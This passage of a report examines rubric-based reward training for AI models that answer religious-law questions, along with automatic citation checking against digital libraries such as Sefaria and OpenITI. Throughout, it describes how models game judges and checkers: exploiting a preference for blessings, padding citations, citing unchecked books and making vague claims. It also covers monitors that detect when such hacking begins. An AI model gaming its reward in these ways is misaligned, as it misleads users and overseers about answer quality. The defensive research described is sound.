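The result for blessings suggests a risk in training models on fatwas. Competent muftis routinely use pious formulas, so a model is likely to produce them alongside good answers from the start. If a judge even slightly prefers answers that contain them, the model could quickly learn to exploit that preference. The experiment can't show how strong the preference is in real judges, since the researchers supplied the bonus themselves. Blessings had no such effect in the tests on following instructions, perhaps because they rarely appeared there. A developer could remove the formulas before the judge sees an answer, as long as the legal terms stay intact.

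Developers may also be able to catch the problem in their training records. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each run, but not the separate rubric scores. The agent's estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read the records one step at a time, each missed three of the six cases.

### Hiding some of the criteria

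A model can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criterion rewards it at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) therefore left out a random part of each rubric every time they calculated the training score. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stricter judge on separate medical and scientific tests.

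When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on full medical rubrics, its score from the stricter judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge on the same test rose to 72 per cent. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stricter judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points on full rubrics.

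Giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most worked worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, which is further evidence that weights are a poor defence. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric could keep rewarding the same shortcut. For example, "cites classical works" and "gives references" would be dropped together.

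Dropout had no measurable effect on citations. In science, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models passed at most 0.8 per cent of the citation criteria under the stricter judge, with or without dropout.

Random dropout could also do harm if it removed the ruling criterion. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it could drop only one of the four in the rubric with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1. It would drop the ruling in a quarter of those cases. A wrong answer with citations, breadth and style would then get full marks, and a plain right answer would get nothing. A developer who uses dropout for religious law should always keep the ruling and strictness criteria.

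### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before a model learns them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that does this with several language models. One writes an answer meant to get full marks despite a serious defect. A judge applies the rubric, and a separate quality judge decides whether the defect is real. If the attack succeeds, another model revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

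In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revised rubric adds a check.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time. The best competing method reached 74.0 per cent and RubricArmor 77.1. Most of the gain depended on writing a bad answer, since only describing possible defects reached 71.7 per cent. The average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria in one set of tests.

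They then trained three models on the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This suggests less gaming through length and formatting, but the evidence is indirect because, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, the researchers didn't measure undeserved credit during training.

A scholar could attack the Hanbali rubric in the same way. Without the strictness criterion, the answer "Yes, provided that nobody has yet prayed for him" might pass, because it says the prayer is allowed. The attack would show why the criterion is necessary, but a language model that doesn't know the Hanbali ruling could not recognise the defect. For religious law, the quality judge would need the answer key or would have to be an adjudicator.

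### Six scores for Islamic essays

Separate scores can still obscure the most important one, as an evaluation of AI-written Islamic content shows. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, asked GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar to write essays on fifty titles from Islamic blogs, covering law, interpretation of the Qur'an, hadith, theology and conduct. OpenAI's o3, which could look up verses and search the web, scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Four covered structure, focus on the theme, clarity and originality, and two covered Islamic accuracy and the use of sources.

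The overall score gave all six criteria equal weight, so style and structure accounted for two thirds of it. On the law essays, GPT-4o averaged 3.90, Ansari 3.79 and Fanar 3.04.

| Model | Four scores for style and structure | Islamic accuracy | Citations | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Fanar | 3.48 | 2.65 | 1.55 | 3.02 |

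Ansari scored slightly higher overall than GPT-4o even though its accuracy was lower. Each model's accuracy and citation scores average 3.45, so Ansari's lead comes entirely from style and structure. The lead is tiny, but averaging the six scores allows much larger distortions. An essay with 5 for all four writing scores and the lowest possible mark for both accuracy and citations would average 3.67, almost the same as GPT-4o's overall score.

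None of the criteria covered whether an essay gave a particular school's ruling. One essay described the animal sacrifice at Eid al-Adha as recommended but not obligatory. The judge noted that this is the majority view but that Hanafis consider the sacrifice obligatory, and called the statement "incomplete rather than false". That assessment was reasonable for an essay addressed to a general audience, but the statement would be wrong as an answer to someone who asked for the Hanafi ruling.

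Mushtaq and colleagues also had an AI agent compare the three essays on each title side by side. It ranked Ansari's essay first for Islamic accuracy on 42 of the 50 titles, although GPT-4o had the higher average accuracy score when essays were marked individually, 3.93 to 3.68. The two methods therefore produced different winners on what was supposed to be the same quality. A human evaluator reviewed the agent's output and saw no need for changes, but one reviewer can't establish which method was closer to the truth. The researchers used their scores only to compare finished models. If a developer trained a model on the overall average, an extra point for originality could raise its score as much as an extra point for accuracy.

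### The jurist's overall judgement

A jurist might object that correct parts don't guarantee a good answer. Suppose an answer gives the Hanbali ruling correctly, cites al-Mardawi, and then spends three paragraphs on Ahmad ibn Hanbal's reported disapproval. Every sentence may be true, and the answer never says that the prayer is forbidden. It could meet every criterion in the sample rubric and still lead a reader to conclude that a careful Hanbali should not perform the prayer. An experienced mufti would notice the misleading emphasis at once.

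Research on how well LLM judges match people gives the objection some support. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent advantage for separate criteria. On one set of student essays, most versions with separate criteria matched human scores slightly better than the full overall instructions did. On two other sets, the overall instructions did better than most of those versions. On instruction-following tasks, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.536 with overall instructions and 0.167 with separate criteria. By contrast, *ResearchQA* (2025) found that rubrics helped LLM judges predict which of two scholarly answers experts would prefer.

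Agreement with jurists' overall ratings is also an imperfect test of separate criteria, because those ratings may already favour citations and style. If they do, criteria that correct for this preference would match the ratings less well.

The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that a developer can keep an overall judgement without giving up the checklist. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score produced a model about as appropriate as the one produced by the best grouped rubric. The judge saw the criteria, so this isn't evidence for unguided impressions.

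For religious law, the safest way to use the jurist's overall judgment is probably as a veto. After marking the criteria, the jurist would answer one more question: would a follower of this school who relied on the answer act as the school teaches? A "no" would reduce the score to 0, and a "yes" would leave it unchanged. This would let the jurist catch a misleading answer without letting admiration for a wrong answer raise its score.

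Jurists' taste could also influence the ratings again if they vetoed correct answers merely for seeming too plain. To discourage this, the developer could require the jurist to identify the misleading passage and say what a reader would wrongly conclude from it. Adjudicators could then review a sample of the vetoes. If they often found that the vetoed answers were plain but correct and not misleading, the developer would know that jurists were using the veto to judge style.

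## Can citations be checked automatically against digital libraries?

In the Hanbali rubric, an answer earns points for its citations only if every reference exists and supports its claim. Scholars don't have time to open every book, so a developer who trains a model on thousands of answers would want a program to check them. Programs can already judge correctly about nine times in ten whether a quoted verse or hadith is accurate. Checking whether a page of a legal manual supports a ruling is harder, and nobody seems to have measured how well programs do it.

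### What the libraries hold

Sefaria is the most widely used Jewish digital library. Religion News Service reports that it holds the contents of about 3,300 volumes. Sefaria counts 318 million words, up from 50 million in 2015, though much of the recent work went into English translations. A reference names the work, chapter and paragraph. For example, the passage about rice at Passover is "Shulchan Arukh, Orach Chayim 453:1". The texts are free to read, and outside programs can query the database directly.

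Dicta, an Israeli centre for the computer analysis of texts, had a library of about 20 million words in 2022, compared with about 200 million in Sefaria's, according to *Introducing BEREL*. Both probably have gaps in recent responsa, because a library needs permission to publish books still under copyright. If a search for a passage by a twentieth-century authority such as Moshe Feinstein fails, the developer should first check whether the library has the volume.

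For Islamic texts, the usual starting point is al-Maktaba al-Shamila ("the comprehensive library"), or Shamela, free software with a large collection of Arabic works and millions of users. KITAB, a research project on Arabic books, traces it to an Egyptian member of an online forum known only as Nafi'. OpenITI combines texts from Shamela and other collections in one corpus for computer analysis. In 2020, about 45 per cent of its texts were from Shamela. KITAB's *OpenITI Release version 2025.1.9* lists 13,320 Arabic texts of 8,755 works by 3,373 authors, or about 2.3 billion words. Anyone can download the whole 5.9-gigabyte corpus.

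OpenITI keeps several versions of some books, so it identifies each file by author, book and version. The files change as editors correct them, so KITAB tells researchers in its *OpenITI documentation* to cite a numbered release. A developer should also use the same release throughout training. Otherwise, a reference that passed earlier in training could fail later. Some files are less reliable because nobody has corrected the scanning software's output. The OpenITI (2022) release included 246 such texts.

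These totals don't show how well the libraries cover each school. The "Shia" label on some OpenITI files records which online library supplied the text, not the author's school. The Aga Khan Library's page *Ahl al-Bayt Library online* describes a separate database of about 18,000 volumes in Arabic and Persian, including works of law and biographies of the imams. For halakha, Sobkin complained that the digitised sources lean towards Ashkenazi authorities. A developer can measure coverage by looking up each book on the ranked list behind the answer key. If the Maliki manuals at the top of that list are missing, a collection of 2.3 billion words is of little use for Maliki law.

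### Three citations, six steps

Suppose an Ashkenazi asks about rice and lentils at Passover, and a model's answer cites Isserles's gloss on Orach Chayim 453:1 three times.

- It quotes him accurately: "The custom in Ashkenaz is to be restrictive."
- It quotes a sentence that he never wrote: "Legumes in the house are like leaven in the house."
- It states, without quoting him, that he requires Ashkenazim to remove lentils from the cupboard.

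| Step | True citation | Fabricated quotation | Unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the citation | Found | Found | Found |
| 2. Resolve it to a passage | Gloss on 453:1 | Gloss on 453:1 | Gloss on 453:1 |
| 3. Normalise the spelling | Done | Done | Done |
| 4. Match the quotation | Matches | No match in the gloss or elsewhere | Nothing to match |
| 5. Test whether the passage supports the claim | It does | Already failed | It doesn't: the gloss allows legumes in the house |
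| 6. Check the work's authority for this user | Isserles is authoritative for Ashkenazim | Already failed | Already failed |

A program that checked only whether the reference exists would pass all three.

The second step is easy for "Orach Chayim 453:1", which is the same in every edition. Volume and page numbers depend on the printing, and editions of the same hadith collection can number the hadiths differently. The program needs a table that converts between numberings, or it must search the whole work for the quoted words. Searching the rest of the library as well can reveal a misattribution.

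Spelling is a particular problem in rabbinic Hebrew, where writers mix in Aramaic and may spell a word with or without its vowel letters. *Introducing BEREL* also estimates that one word in every five to ten in a typical printed text is an abbreviation. If one word in ten is abbreviated and the model writes every word in full, a twenty-word quotation has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of matching the printed text exactly. The program therefore has to expand the abbreviations before it compares the two.

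The checking program also has to tolerate small differences in wording, but not too many. Dropping "not" from a twenty-word sentence leaves 95 per cent of the words unchanged, so a program that accepts any quotation at least 90 per cent similar to the source would accept one that reverses the ruling.

For the fifth step, a language model can decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The model needs the surrounding paragraphs too, because legal books record opinions that their authors reject. For example, a Hanafi manual may set out the Shafi'i argument before answering it, and a model that read only the matching sentence could attribute the Shafi'i view to the Hanafi author.

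The last step catches errors that all the others miss. If the model told the Ashkenazi that rice is permitted and cited Karo's ruling in the same paragraph, the quotation would be accurate and support the claim, but Ashkenazim do not follow that ruling. Digital libraries record authors and titles, but not which opinions later jurists adopted. The developer has to supply that information, including cases where the *Minhaj* labels an opinion *mashhur* but the Shafi'i school relies on another.

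### Checking verses and hadiths

The best measurements cover the first four steps for Islam's two main sources, the Qur'an and hadith. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) describe a contest based on six models' answers to 251 questions. They had told the models to cite both sources. Experts in Islamic studies marked each quotation as correct or incorrect and supplied the right text where there was one. Teams then built programs for three tasks, each tested on 104 answers.

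| Task | Best program | Simplest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the quotations | 90.1 | 36.2 (mark nothing) |
| Judge whether each quotation is correct | 89.8% | 70.0% (call them all correct) |
| Supply the correct text | 68.2% | 67.5% (call every error uncorrectable) |

The first row is an F1 score, which falls if a program misses part of a quotation or marks text outside it. Lists of typical introductory phrases, such as "God Almighty said", were not enough to find quotations reliably, and the team that relied on such rules scored 67.0.

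About two thirds of the incorrect quotations had no genuine text that could replace them, as the simplest strategy in the last row shows. Most of the errors were therefore not slips in quoting a real verse or hadith, which helps explain why programs were much better at rejecting quotations than at correcting them.

Programs checked verses more accurately than hadiths. The Qur'an is short and its wording is fixed, while the hadith collections are large and their wording varies. One team required a quoted hadith to appear word for word in the collections and judged 76.7 per cent of hadiths correctly. Another let a language model accept small differences and judged 86.6 per cent correctly. On verses the two teams scored almost the same, at 90.2 and 91.2 per cent. Their systems differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that a checker needs different rules for different kinds of text.

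When a program that checks quotations with 90 per cent accuracy is used in training, its penalties become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose the program is right about 90 per cent of correct quotations and 90 per cent of incorrect ones, and the model is penalised for each quotation it flags. If 300 of the model's 1,000 quotations are wrong, the program flags 270 of them along with 70 correct ones, so most of the penalties are deserved. If the model improves until only 50 are wrong, the program flags 45 of them and 95 correct ones. About two thirds of the penalties then fall on accurate quotations, and further training could make the model worse.

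One remedy is to let the system abstain. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin combined seven sets of model outputs for the correction task and had the system abstain when the outputs disagreed too much. It abstained on 44 per cent of cases and reached 94 per cent accuracy on the rest. Scholars could review the cases it left out, which would still save them more than half the work.

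The 2025 contest ignored verse numbers and the names of narrators. The experts also did not judge whether a quotation was relevant to the question, so a genuine verse about fasting would pass in an answer about divorce. The 2026 edition addresses both gaps. It treats the verse, the text of a hadith, the chain of narrators and the claimed source as separate fragments (IslamicEval, *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*). In a new task, programs decide whether a citation is relevant to the question (Magdy, 2026, *Call for Participation*).

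### Detecting errors without a library

Some programs judge answers without looking anything up. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes the HalluScoring contest, whose organisers banned search tools and ran the programs on hidden test questions. For the Islamic task, a program had to decide whether an answer by Fanar contained an error and then pick the right answer from six options. The final score averaged the F1 score for the first step and the share of questions on which the program got both steps right.

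The best program scored 88.2 when the six options were available during the first step and 85.9 when they weren't. The organisers' baseline scored 66.2 and 62.8, respectively. The test answers came from a strictly labelled collection that Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues built for *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026). An answer with the right conclusion still counted as an error if it contained a wrong verse number or a false attribution. By that standard, 497 of Fanar's 1,000 Islamic answers were wrong.

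Ziani reports a higher score, 91.2, on 600 questions released by the organisers. But the list of training data includes 600 items from the same collection, so the system may have seen the test answers. Ziani also gave credit for the right option even when the first step was wrong, whereas the official formula gives none in that case.

One of Ziani's examples shows that a program can detect an error without identifying the correct answer. Fanar had named Anas ibn Malik as the last of Muhammad's companions to die. The system flagged this claim as false, then chose it as the correct answer.

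Such detectors may also fail when the answers change. In a HalluScoring task on general questions, the leading program's score fell from 94.1 on the development questions to 77.2 on the hidden ones. The score is the percentage chance that the program rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would give 50. The hidden questions were harder because they all came from a set chosen to make models hallucinate. Training a model on a detector's verdicts would also change the answers, since the model would learn to write what the detector accepts. A library's text stays the same, so it is a safer basis for a training score.

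### Recognising a citation and recalling one

In a test on American case law, AI models scored much higher at checking citations than at producing them. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models questions based on 1,000 real court opinions, with no database to search. The models scored between 41 and 96 out of 100 at checking citations they were given, but none scored above 7 at naming the cases that the court had cited.

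The gap is real, but the scoring exaggerates it. In the task of spotting wrong volume or page numbers, a model that always claimed an error and never gave the right correction would score 40. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. The models did better at checking whether a case supported a legal principle, with scores from 67 to 96, but the question in the published example names the correct case before asking about a wrong one. The scoring for producing citations is also harsh, because a relevant case counts as a mistake if the court did not cite it.

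SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal texts, had the best score for spotting errors, 75.6, but scored only about 4 at producing citations. So specialised training may help a model notice a faulty reference without enabling it to recall the right one. Telling models not to guess didn't improve their recall either. The instruction made Llama 3.1 8B decline 37 per cent of the time, but almost none of its citations were correct. These results suggest it is better to give the checker the passage than to ask it to judge from memory.

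Access to a library can also help the model that writes the answer. Bhatia and colleagues found that retrieving verses improved correctness, and a very small comparison suggests the same for legal questions. In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, a blog post for the Berlin research centre ZMO, Holm put three questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat and Usul.ai, which searches Shamela, OpenITI and other libraries before answering. Usul.ai scored 8 out of a possible 9, ahead of DeepSeek with 6, ChatGPT with 4 and Mistral with 2. The comparison had only one scorer and three questions, and a one-point change would halve Usul.ai's lead over DeepSeek.

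One citation that Holm marked wrong also shows why a checker should search the cited book's full text. Asked about the saying "Seek knowledge even unto China", ChatGPT called it inauthentic and cited al-Khatib al-Baghdadi's *History of Baghdad*. Holm counted this as the wrong book because its subject is the city's history. But the work is largely a biographical dictionary that contains many hadiths, and hadith scholars list it among the sources of this saying, so ChatGPT's reference may well have been right.

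### What a library can't settle

A digital library can be used to confirm that a hadith appears in a collection, but not that it is sound. Critics disagree about individual reports, and near-identical versions can appear in several collections with different attributions. Abdelaal and colleagues test models on four grades, from authentic to fabricated, but a question can have one right grade only if it is based on one critic's grading. A developer should choose the critic in advance and penalise an answer only if it misstates that critic's grade. A school may rely on a hadith that later critics consider weak. An answer that reports the hadith as the school's evidence is faithful, provided it doesn't call the hadith sound.

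Some correct rulings have no text to match. A rabbi may rule by telephone, and al-Akiti sends students to a living teacher as well as to the latest manuals. Paraphrases are also hard to check because they contain no quoted words to search for. A program has to find the relevant passage by its meaning, and two jurists can describe almost the same case but rule differently because of one condition.

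Uneven digitisation is the most serious limit for smaller schools. In *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, Haque and Islam (2026) found that hadith research still relies on a narrow range of books and largely neglects obscure collections and commentaries. The experts for IslamicEval 2025 checked hadiths against the six canonical Sunni collections. By that standard, a genuine report found only in the *Muwatta'*, the hadith collection of the Maliki school's founder, could count as an error.

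Suppose 90 per cent of a model's references are genuine for both Hanafi and Zaydi law, but the library holds 95 per cent of the Hanafi books the model cites and 60 per cent of the Zaydi ones. A checker that treats every reference it can't find as fabricated would reject 14.5 per cent of the Hanafi references and 46 per cent of the Zaydi ones. The model would then learn in training to avoid Zaydi books, or to answer Zaydi questions from better-digitised Sunni ones.

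The checker therefore needs a third verdict, "can't check", for books missing from the library, but a model could exploit it. Suppose a true reference earns 1 point, a false one loses 1 and an uncheckable one earns 0. A model whose references are right 40 per cent of the time would average −0.2 on books in the library, so it would score better by citing books the library lacks. Scholars could remove this incentive by checking a random fifth of the uncheckable references themselves and multiplying the points for those by five. At the same accuracy, the model would again average −0.2, so it would gain nothing by citing missing books.

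### When the checker sets the score

Once the checker's verdict counts toward the training score, the model learns to satisfy exactly what the checker tests. Suppose the score is 1 if the reference exists and 0 if it doesn't. By the standard formula for training, a strength of 2 multiplies the probability of every real reference, relative to an invented one, by e², or about 7.4. The table uses hypothetical starting percentages to compare this with a score that requires the passage to support the claim.

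| Reference in the answer | Before training | Score requires existence | Score requires support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question whose source the model knows** | | | |
| Real and supports the claim | 50% | 68% | 88% |
| Real but doesn't support it | 20% | 27% | 5% |
| Invented | 30% | 5% | 7% |
| **Question whose source it doesn't know** | | | |
| Real and supports the claim | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Real but doesn't support it | 40% | 83% | 40% |
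| Invented | 60% | 17% | 60% |

The existence check raises the share of supporting references from 50 to 68 per cent when the model has learned the source. When it hasn't, every reference is still false, but most now lead to a real page. A reader who looks up the title will find the book and may stop there, so the remaining errors become harder to catch.

Requiring support fixes the first case but does not change the second, because all the answers there score 0. A small reward for "I don't know" would make the model admit ignorance more often than it gives either kind of false reference.

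The developer also has to decide how to combine the verdicts on several references. Counting only the verified ones rewards padding and can hide an increase in errors. The IslamicEval contest included a version of Google's Gemma 2 with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised the share of correct verses from 65 to 82 per cent and the share of correct hadiths from 38 to 63 per cent. But the model also quoted almost three times as many verses, and its total number of wrong quotations rose from about 420 to about 466. The model was not trained on a checker's score, but a checker that counted only verified quotations would have scored it higher with retrieval. The Hanbali rubric avoids this problem because extra references earn nothing.

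A model could still learn to game a support check by making vague claims that almost any passage supports, or by quoting "Actions are judged by intentions" in every answer. The checker should therefore compare the cited passage with the sentence that states the ruling and its conditions, rather than with whichever sentence the model put next to the citation. In the lentil example, that sentence is "You must remove them from the cupboard", and Isserles's gloss contradicts it.
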